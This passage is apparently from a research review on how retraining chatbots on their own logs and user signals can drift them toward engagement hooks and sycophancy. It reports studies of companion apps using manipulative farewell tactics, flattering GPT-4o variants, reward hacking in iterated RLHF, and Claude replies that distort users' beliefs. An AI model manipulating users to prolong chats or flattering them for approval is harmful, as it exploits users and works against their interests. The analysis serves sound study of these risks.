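Researchers have studied imitation without labels mostly as model collapse, the degradation of models that train on text from earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The first model had a perplexity of 34 (lower means better prediction of real text). Its successors' perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher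 when the researchers kept none of the original data, but only slightly higher when each round included a random 10% of it. The generated text came from beam search, which Taori and Hashimoto had found unstable, so the results may overstate the damage for models that sample.

Shumailov and colleagues also proved that finite samples alone can cause collapse. Each dataset misses some rare events by chance, and a model that copies the dataset perfectly can never produce them again. After enough rounds, only one outcome remains. Each outcome's chance of being the last one equals its original probability, so a style with a 20% share would take over in 20% of cases and vanish in the other 80%. This drift doesn't raise or lower a style's share on average, so it gives no reason to expect more hooks. It is also slow in large datasets. With 10,000 independent conversations, chance would typically move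 a 20% rate by about 0.4 percentage points in one round, whereas length bias moved it by 18 points in the invented example.

How serious collapse is depends partly on how researchers define it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions across 28 papers, some of which conflict. They argue that the most alarming predictions come from experiments that delete all earlier data after every round, a practice they consider unrealistic for pre-training. They still regard the loss of rare kinds of text as a real threat.

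Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, directly tested the effect of deleting data. They pre-trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a set of simple children's stories, then had each model write a new set of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on real test stories rose with every generation. When they added the new stories to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. The larger quantity of data only partly explains this, because models trained on purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate still got worse, though more slowly.

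Their mathematical analysis of a simpler, linear model explains why accumulation helps. Round i supplies only about 1/i of the pool, so its random error adds about 1/i² to the squared error. The total error stays bounded because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite.

A bias that points the same way every round keeps adding up instead of averaging out, because its contributions shrink only as 1/i and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. In the invented example, if the developer starts with a pool in which 20% of turns use hooks and adds an equal number of logged turns each round, the crude learner's hooking rate would rise to 29%, 36% and 42% over three rounds and to about 62% after ten. Accumulation would slow length-biased drift considerably, but hooks would still eventually take over.

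Fresh data works better for an ideal learner than for the crude one. Hardt proves that if a fixed share of every round's data is fresh and the rest comes from the latest model, the ideal learner converges to the fresh distribution. With half the data fresh, the remaining gap halves each round. The share can shrink over time, as long as the sum of the shares over all rounds is infinite. Convergence is much slower if the developer keeps all the old data. Suppose half of each round's new data is fresh and the starting pool is the same size as each round's addition. Cutting the gap to a tenth of its original size then takes about 125 rounds, compared with four if the developer discards the old data.

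Experiments with small amounts of fresh data have been less encouraging. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed proportions of real data do not stop collapse, but that enough human data does. How much is enough remains an open question. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Kazdan and colleagues that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone. These findings are compatible with Hardt's theorem because it assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round, which excludes the errors that cause collapse.

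### Has anyone measured it in a chatbot?

No published study appears to have measured length-biased drift in a chatbot. Collapse experiments mostly use stories, articles or posts, which no user can prolong. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) has a design that researchers could adapt. In each generation, the experimenters fine-tune a new small model on 4,000 posts from an accumulated pool, then add another 4,000 to the pool, choosing what share the model writes and what share people write.

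Researchers could test for length bias by replacing the posts with conversations and training two models on the same logs, one with all turns weighted equally and the other with all conversations weighted equally. They would then need to compare how often each model uses hooks in reply to the same opening messages. Counting hooks across all logged turns would mislead them, because in the invented example hooks make up 38% of turns before any retraining.

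## How selection enters without an engagement goal

Hardt's ideal learner does not drift because it copies every logged reply with equal weight. Selection makes the weights unequal. Suppose 1,000 users open with the same request, and some step between the logs and the next model gives more weight to hooking replies than to plain ones. Even a learner with unlimited data and capacity will then hook more often, though the developer may have added that step only to improve quality.

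### A small advantage, repeated

One rule covers every kind of selection:

new share = old share × (weight of the behaviour / average weight of all replies).

The weight can be the fraction of such replies that a filter keeps, the number of copies of each that go into the training set, or the chance that a user picks one.

In an invented example, 10% of a chatbot's replies contain a hook, and a quality filter keeps 30% of hooking replies and 25% of the others. The filter keeps 25.5% of replies overall, so the next model hooks in 10% × 30/25.5, or 11.8%, of its replies. Each round multiplies the ratio of hooking to other replies by 30/25, or 1.2. Ten rounds multiply it by about 6.2, which raises the ratio from 1:9 to about 0.69:1 and the share of replies with a hook from 10% to about 41%. The first round adds less than two percentage points, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

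If two filters act on the same batch independently, their effects multiply. A second filter that keeps hooking replies only 0.8 times as often as plain ones would reduce the factor from 1.2 to 0.96, and hooks would slowly decline. A developer therefore can't infer the direction of drift from one filter.

Fresh data limits the effect, as it did with length bias. The hook rate would settle at about 12% if half of each round's data came from an outside source with 10% hooks, and at about 51% if only a tenth did.

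### Filters and inferred labels

A filter that scores single replies causes drift towards longer conversations if replies with hooks score higher than other replies to the same message, and if hooks make conversations longer. Hooks might raise scores because, for instance, graders read a closing offer as a sign of thoroughness.

A filter that judges whole conversations can cause drift toward hooks even if nobody likes them. Suppose a developer keeps every conversation with at least one thumbs-up, and users give a thumbs-up to 5% of replies whatever their style. A conversation with 4 replies has a 19% chance of passing, and one with 10 replies has a 40% chance. If a hook in the opening reply extends a conversation from 4 replies to 10, the odds of opening with a hook more than double in one round of retraining. Weighting conversations equally in training would not help, because the filter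 has already removed a larger share of the short ones. A filter that discards any conversation with a flagged reply favours short conversations instead. If reviewers flag 5% of replies, 81% of the 4-reply conversations survive and 60% of the 10-reply ones.

Labels inferred from the user's next message can be closer to an engagement target than they look. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, an older Meta chatbot, to predict how a user will respond (*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*). They had the chatbot write 20 candidate replies and picked the one the classifier scored highest. In one version, the classifier predicted only whether the user would write back.

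| How the reply was chosen | Asks for information | Controversial | Unfriendly | Human preference over the original chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% | – |
| Most probable of 20 candidates | 43.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% | +3.0 points |
| User likely to write back | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1.0 |
| User likely to respond with joy, in five or more words | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% | +9.5 |

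Selecting replies that users were likely to answer made the replies more provocative, and human judges liked them no better. The replies also contained more questions, but this is weaker evidence because picking the most probable candidate produced most of the increase. Pang and colleagues did not retrain the chatbot or deploy it again, so their results describe only one round of selection.

A developer who trains on whether the user writes back has an explicit engagement objective, even if the label has another name. Removing conversations from the training data when the user didn't reply also selects for user replies.

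Labels based on what the user says avoid this problem but introduce other errors. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, fine-tuned small shopping agents every night on the attempts a judge accepted. One version of the judge read only the simulated user's request and reaction, and mistook polite resignation ("thank you for trying") for approval. Three of the five runs with this judge collapsed after training on the first night's mislabelled failures. In a second environment, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had done the task, and 80% of the attempts the judge accepted were failures for which customers had thanked the agent. Such errors would lengthen conversations only if they were more common after replies that keep people talking. Warm replies might well attract more polite thanks, but Kongsilp did not test this.

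Developers can also train a reward model on reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) examined how reactions to the Meta AI assistant relate to whether new users are still active in their second week. Users whose first-day thumbs-up rate was 10 percentage points higher had 5% higher odds of staying. The link was stronger for "Love" reactions, which the developers chose as their training signal. This is a correlation across users, and people who enjoy chatbots may both react more and return more. Training on reactions would cause drift toward engagement only if, among alternative replies to the same message, those that get more reactions also make the user more likely to continue or return.

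### Why the reference model matters

For a fixed reward, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the exact solution that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Dividing the probability of a hooking reply by that of a plain one cancels Z. If the hooking reply scores higher by Δ, then

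new odds = reference odds × exp(Δ/β).

This is the selection rule again, with exp(Δ/β) as the ratio of the weights. If each round uses the previous model as the reference, the odds after t rounds are the original odds times exp(tΔ/β), the same as after one round with a penalty t times weaker. If every round uses the original model as the reference, the odds stay at the original odds times exp(Δ/β). With Δ/β = 0.18, which gives the factor of 1.2 from the filter example, the hooking rate changes as follows.

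| Round | Reference is the previous model | Reference is the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 22% | 12% |
| 10 | 41% | 12% |
| 20 | 81% | 12% |

The hooking rate can still rise with a fixed reference, because a reward model retrained on new logs may score hooks higher each time. But if the score gap never exceeds G, the odds of hooking never exceed the original odds times exp(G/β). This limit no longer holds if the developer first fine-tunes the reference on recent logs, because that trains the reference on the last model's hooks.

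Experiments broadly fit this picture. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then trained them for several rounds with direct preference optimisation. This method learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The preferred replies always came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. Traits reliably grew stronger, in some runs to an extreme, when each round started from the previous model, which also served as the reference model, but mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the original. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and the trait stopped growing after the second round.

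Roe and colleagues changed the starting weights and the reference together, so their result doesn't show which of the two mattered. They also built in the preference for recent replies instead of observing it in users. Amplification was rare without a preference step, occurring in 12 of 270 trials when they fine-tuned models on free-form documents that earlier models had written.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of reward modelling and reinforcement learning on a 410-million-parameter model, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Restarting each round from the same fine-tuned model was robust but limited how much training could improve the model. Runs with other starting points often failed to recover from early reward hacking. Reward hacking still tended to shrink over the rounds, because new judgements corrected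 the reward model's errors. This process would not correct a hook that the judges themselves prefer.

### When users pick the training data

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when users choose which outputs to keep. In their model, a user sees K independent outputs and picks each one with a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the user's implicit reward for it. The next model trains only on the picks. Each round then raises the average of exp(r) by at least

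((K − 1)/K) · variance of exp(r) / highest value of exp(r).

The increase stops only when all outputs have the same reward. In the limit, the model produces only the highest-reward outputs the first model could produce. No one has to write down the reward or train a model of it. When K is very large, t rounds of picking are equivalent to reinforcement learning from the first model with a KL penalty of β = 1/t, so the penalty weakens with every release.

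The theorem assumes that all users share one fixed reward with an upper limit, that the first model already produces outputs near that limit, and that each new model exactly reproduces the distribution of users' picks. Under the same choice rule, a slight preference compounds. If users see two drafts and choose a hooking one over a plain one 55% of the time, the share of hooking drafts rises from 10% to about 23% in ten rounds of retraining.

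Ferbach and colleagues also showed that selection can shift a trait that isn't part of the selection criterion. They retrained an image generator for ten rounds, each time producing 50,000 images and keeping 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate the output. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top category, whatever that was, the mix of categories still became steadily more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others. A quality score for chatbot replies could indirectly favour hooks in the same way. When real images made up two-thirds of the training data, the mix stayed roughly even, and the average reward rose and then levelled off.

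Later papers relax the assumption of one fixed reward. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) alternates at random between two conflicting preferences and proves that the model settles on a mixture if the two are distinct enough. If they differ only mildly, the majority preference can eliminate the other. For example, if 60% of picks favour hooks and 40% favour plain endings, and each side weights its favourite ten times as heavily as the alternative, the hooking rate in the paper's model with a large K settles at about 62%. If each side weights its favourite only 1.2 times as heavily, hooks eventually take over completely.

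The developer's filter and the users' choices may also conflict. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a process in which the developer filters outputs before the public does. If their favourite outputs do not overlap, the developer determines which outputs remain, and the public only chooses among those. A consistent filter against hooks could therefore outweigh users' taste for them, at least under this model's assumption that the developer filters first.

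Users' tastes may also change with exposure. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) assumes that preferences move towards whatever the current model produces. If the training data consists only of users' picks, an output that starts with a large enough lead can stay dominant, even if users would have come to prefer another after different early exposure. If reference data makes up a large enough share of the training data, the process reaches the same outcome wherever it starts.

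### Which users stay

Users who leave stop producing data, so departures are a form of selection too. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this for services such as speech recognisers, which often work worse for minority accents. For each group of users,

users next round = users now × fraction who stay + new users,

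and the fraction who stay falls as the model's error for that group rises. The developer retrains on whoever remains. In one simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy, and 1,000 new users joined each group in every round. Chance made one group's data slightly scarcer, retraining then served that group slightly worse, and more of its members left. After 500 rounds the group supplied almost no data.

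A simpler case shows why equal treatment can be unstable. Suppose one group's correct answer is −1, the other's is +1, and the model gives everyone the same number. Zero serves both groups equally. But if one group becomes slightly larger, the answer that is best on average moves towards that group's correct answer, so its members stay longer and the answer moves further. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that when the fraction of users who stay is exp(−squared error), any such disturbance grows until the groups are unequal.

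When some users leave a chatbot, the type of reply that gets more approval in the labels can change, even if no one changes their mind. In an invented example, half of new users enjoy hooks and approve of 70% of hooking replies, while the other half approve of only 40%. Both groups approve of 60% of plain replies. Among new users, plain replies therefore get more approval, at 60% against 55%. Suppose the current chatbot already uses hooks fairly often, so that each month it retains 85% of the users who enjoy them and 55% of those who don't. If equal numbers of each group keep joining, the first group eventually makes up 75% of users, and approval of hooking replies rises to 62.5%, above the 60% for plain replies. A reward model trained on these users' labels would then score hooking replies higher, and the next chatbot would drive away more of the second group.

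This can happen only if the users who stay tolerate hooks more than those who leave, and if training averages over the two groups. A model that could use messages or saved history to tell the groups apart could learn to respond to each differently, and the mix of users would then matter much less.

### Which version the developer releases

The choice between finished models may depend on how users will change, even if training does not. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden when a behaviour would improve a learner's performance but the learning algorithm would not find that behaviour. They asked whether adding a second layer of selection could reveal such incentives, including a learner's incentive to change its own future data.

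In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns it half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earns it a full point more in the next. Constant cooperation therefore earns more overall, but an algorithm that optimises only the immediate reward should defect, and ordinary training did produce defection. The researchers then ran many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners now often cooperated, although each was still trained only on its immediate reward. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made cooperation more likely.

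Cooperation emerged even when replacement followed every step, before a cooperative move could have brought any benefit. The researchers' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it is already benefiting. The same could apply to a week-long A/B test, because a version that hooks users today also hooked them earlier in the week, and the test measures the accumulated effect.

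Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which each recommendation changed users' interests and their loyalty to the service. Selecting among 20 recommenders by how accurately they predicted clicks improved accuracy faster. It also made users' interests change more and faster, and the mix of users change faster. The simulation assumed that recommendations affect users, so it shows that selection can amplify these effects but not that they occur in reality. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own influence, greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

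A company that releases whichever candidate does better with users, and then builds the next candidates from it, runs a slow version of this outer loop. Its models will drift towards hooks only if candidates differ in how often they use them, candidates that use them more tend to do better on the measure that decides the release, and later models inherit the released model's habits. That measure could be satisfaction or ratings.

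Selection pressure is weak when there are few candidates. Suppose candidates' hooking rates vary around the current model's with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the correlation between hooking and the test result is 0.3, and both are normally distributed. The expected value of the larger of two standard normal draws is 0.56, so releasing the better-scoring of two candidates raises the hooking rate by 0.56 × 0.3 × 2, or about 0.3 points, on average. Ten such releases would add about 3 points, or about 9 if each were the best of ten candidates. A single release can also do much more damage than this average, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 did.

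### Selection for hooks or for usefulness?

One objection is that these steps may only select for usefulness. A chatbot that asks which country a tenant lives in before it writes a legal letter can write a more useful letter, and it will also get more replies, better ratings and more returning users. If users' implicit reward is how much a reply helped them, then under the theorem of Ferbach and colleagues the chatbot becomes more helpful with each round.

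A difference in how often a filter keeps hooking and plain replies is inconclusive, and it may not even indicate selection for hooks. Suppose the filter keeps 40% of replies to easy requests and 20% of replies to hard ones, regardless of how they end. If half of hooking replies answer easy requests, but only a quarter of plain ones do, the filter keeps 30% of hooking replies and 25% of plain ones. These are the same rates as in the first example, but hooks have no advantage within either kind of request, so an ideal learner would not drift.

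A developer could separate the explanations by adding or removing a hook at random in logged replies and leaving the rest unchanged. Running both versions through the filter or reward model would show whether the hook itself raises the score. Giving them to randomly chosen users would show whether the hook helps, provided the developer measures success by something other than further conversation, such as whether the tenant sent the letter. If the hook raises both the score and the success rate, the pipeline may be selecting hooks because they are useful. If it raises only the score, the pipeline selects them for another reason. The BlenderBot replies chosen to get a response resemble the second pattern, although the judges there rated single replies and not what users achieved.

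A comparison of retention must include people who stopped using the chatbot. The remaining users may be satisfied only because the dissatisfied ones have left. A randomised test can avoid this error if the developer follows everyone assigned to each version and finds out whether those who left had finished what they came to do or had given up.

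## Whether users reward behaviour that keeps them talking

Selection makes a chatbot more engagement-seeking only if the user signals behind it favour that behaviour. "Users like it" can refer to the length of one conversation, return visits, immediate approval of a reply, or later benefit to the user. A tenant who gets a legal letter followed by a teaser might send one more message, give the reply a thumbs-down, come back next month anyway and still lose the deposit. Developers can log the first three measures, but they usually can't see the benefit because it comes after the chat.

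### Longer conversations without more enjoyment

The clearest evidence on conversation length concerns companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), 1,161 US adults talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion's reply, assigned at random, was either a neutral farewell or one of five attempts to delay the exit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated whether they would consider giving up the app.

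| Answer to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100, separate experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressing the user for an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
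| Neediness ("I exist solely for you") | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic lengthened the conversation. The curiosity hook worked best. Much like the landlord teaser, it withholds something and offers it in exchange for a reply. In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, those who got the hook after a 15-minute chat expected no more enjoyment from continuing than those who got a neutral farewell (57 against 58 points out of 100), but they were more curious (68 against 52). The hook worked equally well after a five-minute chat.

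Some of the extra messages came from users who were still trying to end the conversation. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations that had continued after one of the five tactics, and in 75% of them the participant said again that they wanted to leave. When the companion pretended to grab the user's arm, a third of participants objected, one of them with "Are you threatening me?" A label that recorded only whether the user wrote back would count that objection as a success. Pang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they used that label to choose BlenderBot's replies.

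Commercial apps use the same tactics. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play a user and say goodbye 200 times to each of six popular companion apps. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic, ranging from 14% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, used none. The audit doesn't show the cause, which could be written instructions, the characters that users create, or training on user signals.

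### Approval and the wish to return

Sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) has a different effect from hooks because people approve of it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. According to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version of the model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

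Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic version's replies 9% higher and rated their own likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. The preference was at least as large in the other two experiments, where people imagined a conflict and read a single scripted reply.

Because Cheng and colleagues assigned the versions at random, the difference in the replies caused the difference in ratings. But they compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral version, so part of the gap may come from people disliking disapproval. They also asked people whether they would return, but did not track whether they did. Because they fixed the number of turns, the experiment provides no evidence on conversation length.

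A comparison without a deliberately harsh model also found that people reward flattery, though less than they reward useful detail. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. The researchers had fine-tuned two of the models on preferences that these people and about 1,000 others had given two years earlier. One adapted to each individual, and the other learned from everyone's pooled preferences.

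Participants rated the two fine-tuned models 4 to 6 points out of 100 above the original model. The fine-tuned models' replies were longer and more specific than those of the models without this training. They were also more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend, by 0.6 points. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher, and each extra point of specificity with a rating 4.9 points higher. These links are correlational, because the researchers did not vary the traits at random.

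These data also allow a rough estimate of how strong the selection could be. The odds that a participant ranked a model first were 1.18 times as high for each extra point of sycophancy, which corresponds to a 54% chance of beating an otherwise identical rival. If sycophancy causes this preference, the effect stays constant, and a developer repeatedly retrains on users' favourite of two drafts, a style one point more sycophantic would rise from 10% of replies to about 20% in ten rounds.

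Participants did not reliably talk more to models they rated more highly. They rated the model fine-tuned on pooled preferences above the original but wrote no more to it. Only the individually adapted model drew more engagement. Across all four models, a participant's stated favourite matched the model their behaviour favoured only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% for two random picks. Training on message counts and training on ratings would therefore often reward different models.

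### What approval leaves out

People can approve of flattery that leaves them worse off. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants who had talked to the sycophantic version were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a sycophantic reply, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

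Whether this counts as harm depends on who was right. In the scripted conflicts, a large online community had judged the user in the wrong, so weakening the wish to make amends was probably harmful. In the live experiment, some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and the researchers did not follow up on the relationships.

Ratings from a deployed chatbot show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting every message to a romantic partner. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the topic. In a sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than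 average.

When conversations contained signs of actual harm, ratings depended on the type of harm. If the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, approval was still above average. If the user had acted on Claude's advice in a way that conflicted with their own values, approval was well below average, and many of these users expressed regret. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me". A rating therefore reflects harm only if the user gives it after seeing the consequences and recognising them as bad, which someone rating a draft before sending it cannot have done.

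These comparisons are observational. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who dislike being told what to do may leave without rating it. Sharma and colleagues also had no ratings of alternative replies to the same message, so they could not make the comparison that matters most for selection.

Researchers tested whether a reward model favoured distorting replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among them. Choosing from more candidates did not substantially change the share of distorting replies. A bias in users' raw ratings can therefore be much weaker in a reward model trained on broader judgements, although this one did not correct the behaviour either.

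The share of rated interactions with potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A feedback loop would produce this rise, but Sharma and colleagues could not separate changes in the models from changes in who used Claude and who rated it. For example, if better models make fewer plain errors, fewer people will submit ratings to complain about errors, and personal conversations will make up more of the sample.

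### How flattery builds within a conversation

Users and chatbots may also influence each other's flattery before any retraining. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score every message for sycophancy from 1 to 10 in the conversations with at least three user messages. They then tested whether each party's score predicted the other's next score, after accounting for the other's own previous score.

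An extra point of sycophancy in the chatbot's reply predicted 0.06 extra points in the user's next message. An extra point in the user's message predicted 0.15 extra points in the chatbot's next reply. For friend-like behaviour, the corresponding increases were 0.07 and 0.14 points.

These effects are too small to produce a runaway spiral by themselves. Multiplying the two values for sycophancy shows that if the chatbot's score rose by one point, the user's response would raise it by less than another 0.01 points. Real users hardly flattered the chatbots, and 90% of their scores were the minimum. The pattern is also correlational, so a change to a happier subject could have raised both scores.

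When GPT-4o simulated the same participants, more sycophantic user messages predicted less sycophantic replies, the reverse of what happened with people. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments that train chatbots on simulated users, including users that researchers design to be easy to exploit.

If replies become more flattering as a conversation goes on, retraining on data that over-represents long conversations could make the next model's opening replies somewhat more flattering.

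### What users notice and reject

Users might counteract selection by punishing behaviour they find manipulative, but they would first have to notice it. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people 11 conversational scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral reply. Participants readily objected to unsupported agreement, an overconfident tone, commercial bias and intrusions on privacy. They often missed flattery, politeness and wordiness, or accepted them as normal for a chatbot, especially when focused on a task.

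Most participants resisted tactics they considered deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred some of these tactics because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. The study by Shi and colleagues had too few participants to estimate how common these reactions are among chatbot users.

In the conflict experiments reported in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as they did the disapproving one. This may explain why flattery goes unnoticed, and users who mistake it for impartial judgment have no reason to rate it lower.

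Users do react against cruder tactics. In the companion experiments, neediness raised the intention to quit by 24 points, and pretending to restrain the user raised it by 28. Some participants complained on Reddit that the companion was "clingy" or "possessive". Overt flattery can also put users off, as it did after OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

Participants considered the curiosity hook more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it did not increase their intention to quit. If stated intentions predict what people do, selecting training conversations by whether users return would tend to remove needy pleas but keep curiosity hooks.

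### Long conversations and return visits

People who have longer conversations with a chatbot do not necessarily come back more often. Brinkman and Grudin (2024), in *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, analysed the complete chat histories of 2,000 users of Zo, a chatbot that Microsoft ran from 2016 to 2019 and designed to be engaging. The tenth of users with the longest average sessions had relatively few sessions, and the tenth with the most sessions had relatively short ones.

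Long sessions may have tired people out or exposed Zo's limits. Zo remembered almost nothing from one session to the next, so a user who had confided in it had to start again. Today's chatbots often save past conversations, which could weaken this effect.

The way the researchers counted sessions could also explain part of the result. They started a new session whenever a user paused for more than 30 minutes, so 60 messages exchanged with Zo in one evening would count as one long session, while the same 60 spread over a day might count as six short ones.

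The length and number of sessions varied with users' motives. People who treated Zo as a girlfriend averaged 40 exchanges per session over 10 sessions, and those who treated it as a friend averaged 23 exchanges over 12 sessions. People who came mainly for games and other set features averaged 8 exchanges over 3 sessions. Many of those who treated Zo as a friend seemed to be young people with few friends, so loneliness could have caused both their long sessions and their frequent visits.

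Brinkman and Grudin note that their data are correlational. The logs show that long sessions and frequent visits don't always go together, but not that lengthening a conversation drives people away. In Chai's randomised tests on live users, however, conversation length and retention rose together.

### Which quantities move together

Which behaviour retraining favours depends on what the label records. Selecting for whether the user sends another message would favour hooks and even needy pleas, while selecting for immediate approval would favour flattery. The effect on return visits is less certain, because the experiments on flattery and farewells measured only what people said they would do. The table lists the evidence for each pair of quantities.

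| Pair | What happened | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation length and return visits | Rose together at Chai; needy pleas lengthened chats but raised the intention to quit; inversely related among Zo's heaviest users | Randomised for Chai and the pleas (stated intention, separate experiments); correlational for Zo |
| Conversation length and approval | Diverged: hooks added messages but no expected enjoyment | Randomised |
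| Conversation length and later benefit | Unknown: the farewell experiments did not measure later benefit | None |
| Return visits and approval | Rose together with flattery; "Love" reactions at Meta also went with retention | Randomised for flattery (stated intention); correlational for Meta |
| Return visits and later benefit | Diverged: flattery raised the intention to return and lowered willingness to repair a conflict | Randomised, but both measures are stated intentions |
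| Approval and later benefit | Diverged with flattery; Claude's ratings were high for potential harm and low where users regretted their actions | Randomised for flattery; correlational for Claude |

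## What studies of recommender systems show

Recommender systems choose which videos, products or posts to show a user. Companies were retraining these systems on their own logs long before chatbots based on large language models existed, so researchers have had time to study the resulting feedback loops in simulations and on live platforms. Most of this research is about whether the things people see or choose become less varied. That differs from engagement-seeking, but it involves the same step, in which one model's output becomes the next model's training data.

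Users can click only on what they see. A recommender scores the items in its catalogue, displays the top few, logs the clicks and trains its next version on them. Suppose viewers would enjoy two videos equally, but the first model ranks one of them first and the other fiftieth. The top video will collect nearly all the clicks, and if the next model is trained on clicks as a measure of taste, it will rank that video first again. The clicks therefore reflect both what people like and what the old model showed them, a problem called algorithmic confounding.

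### Narrower choices with unchanged tastes

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, tested whether this mixing could make people's choices more alike even if their tastes never changed. They simulated 100 users, added ten new items at every step and had each user pick one item per step. Users had a good idea of what they would enjoy, but they also favored higher-ranked items. The simulation multiplied each item's apparent value by n^(−0.8), where n is its rank, so a user would pick the tenth item over the first only if it seemed more than six times as valuable.

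The researchers compared recommenders that trained once, after 50 steps, with recommenders that retrained at every step from the tenth to the hundredth. They measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the user the recommender considered most similar, and compared this with the overlap under ideal recommendations. When the recommenders trained only once, the excess overlap was small and soon faded. When they retrained repeatedly, it kept growing under all four standard algorithms, but users did not value their choices correspondingly more. Users who got less value tended to be those whose choices had become most like the similar user's.

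The two conditions differ mainly in how often the recommender trains on its own logs, so this comes close to the controlled comparison that the chatbot question needs. However, the result depends on which of two reasonable ways of pairing users the measurement uses. When Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) replicated the simulation in *Simulation as Experiment*, they first paired users by their true tastes instead of by the recommender's current estimate of those tastes. With this change, which affected one line among hundreds of lines of code, two of the algorithms made users less alike than ideal recommendations would have, reversing the original finding for those algorithms.

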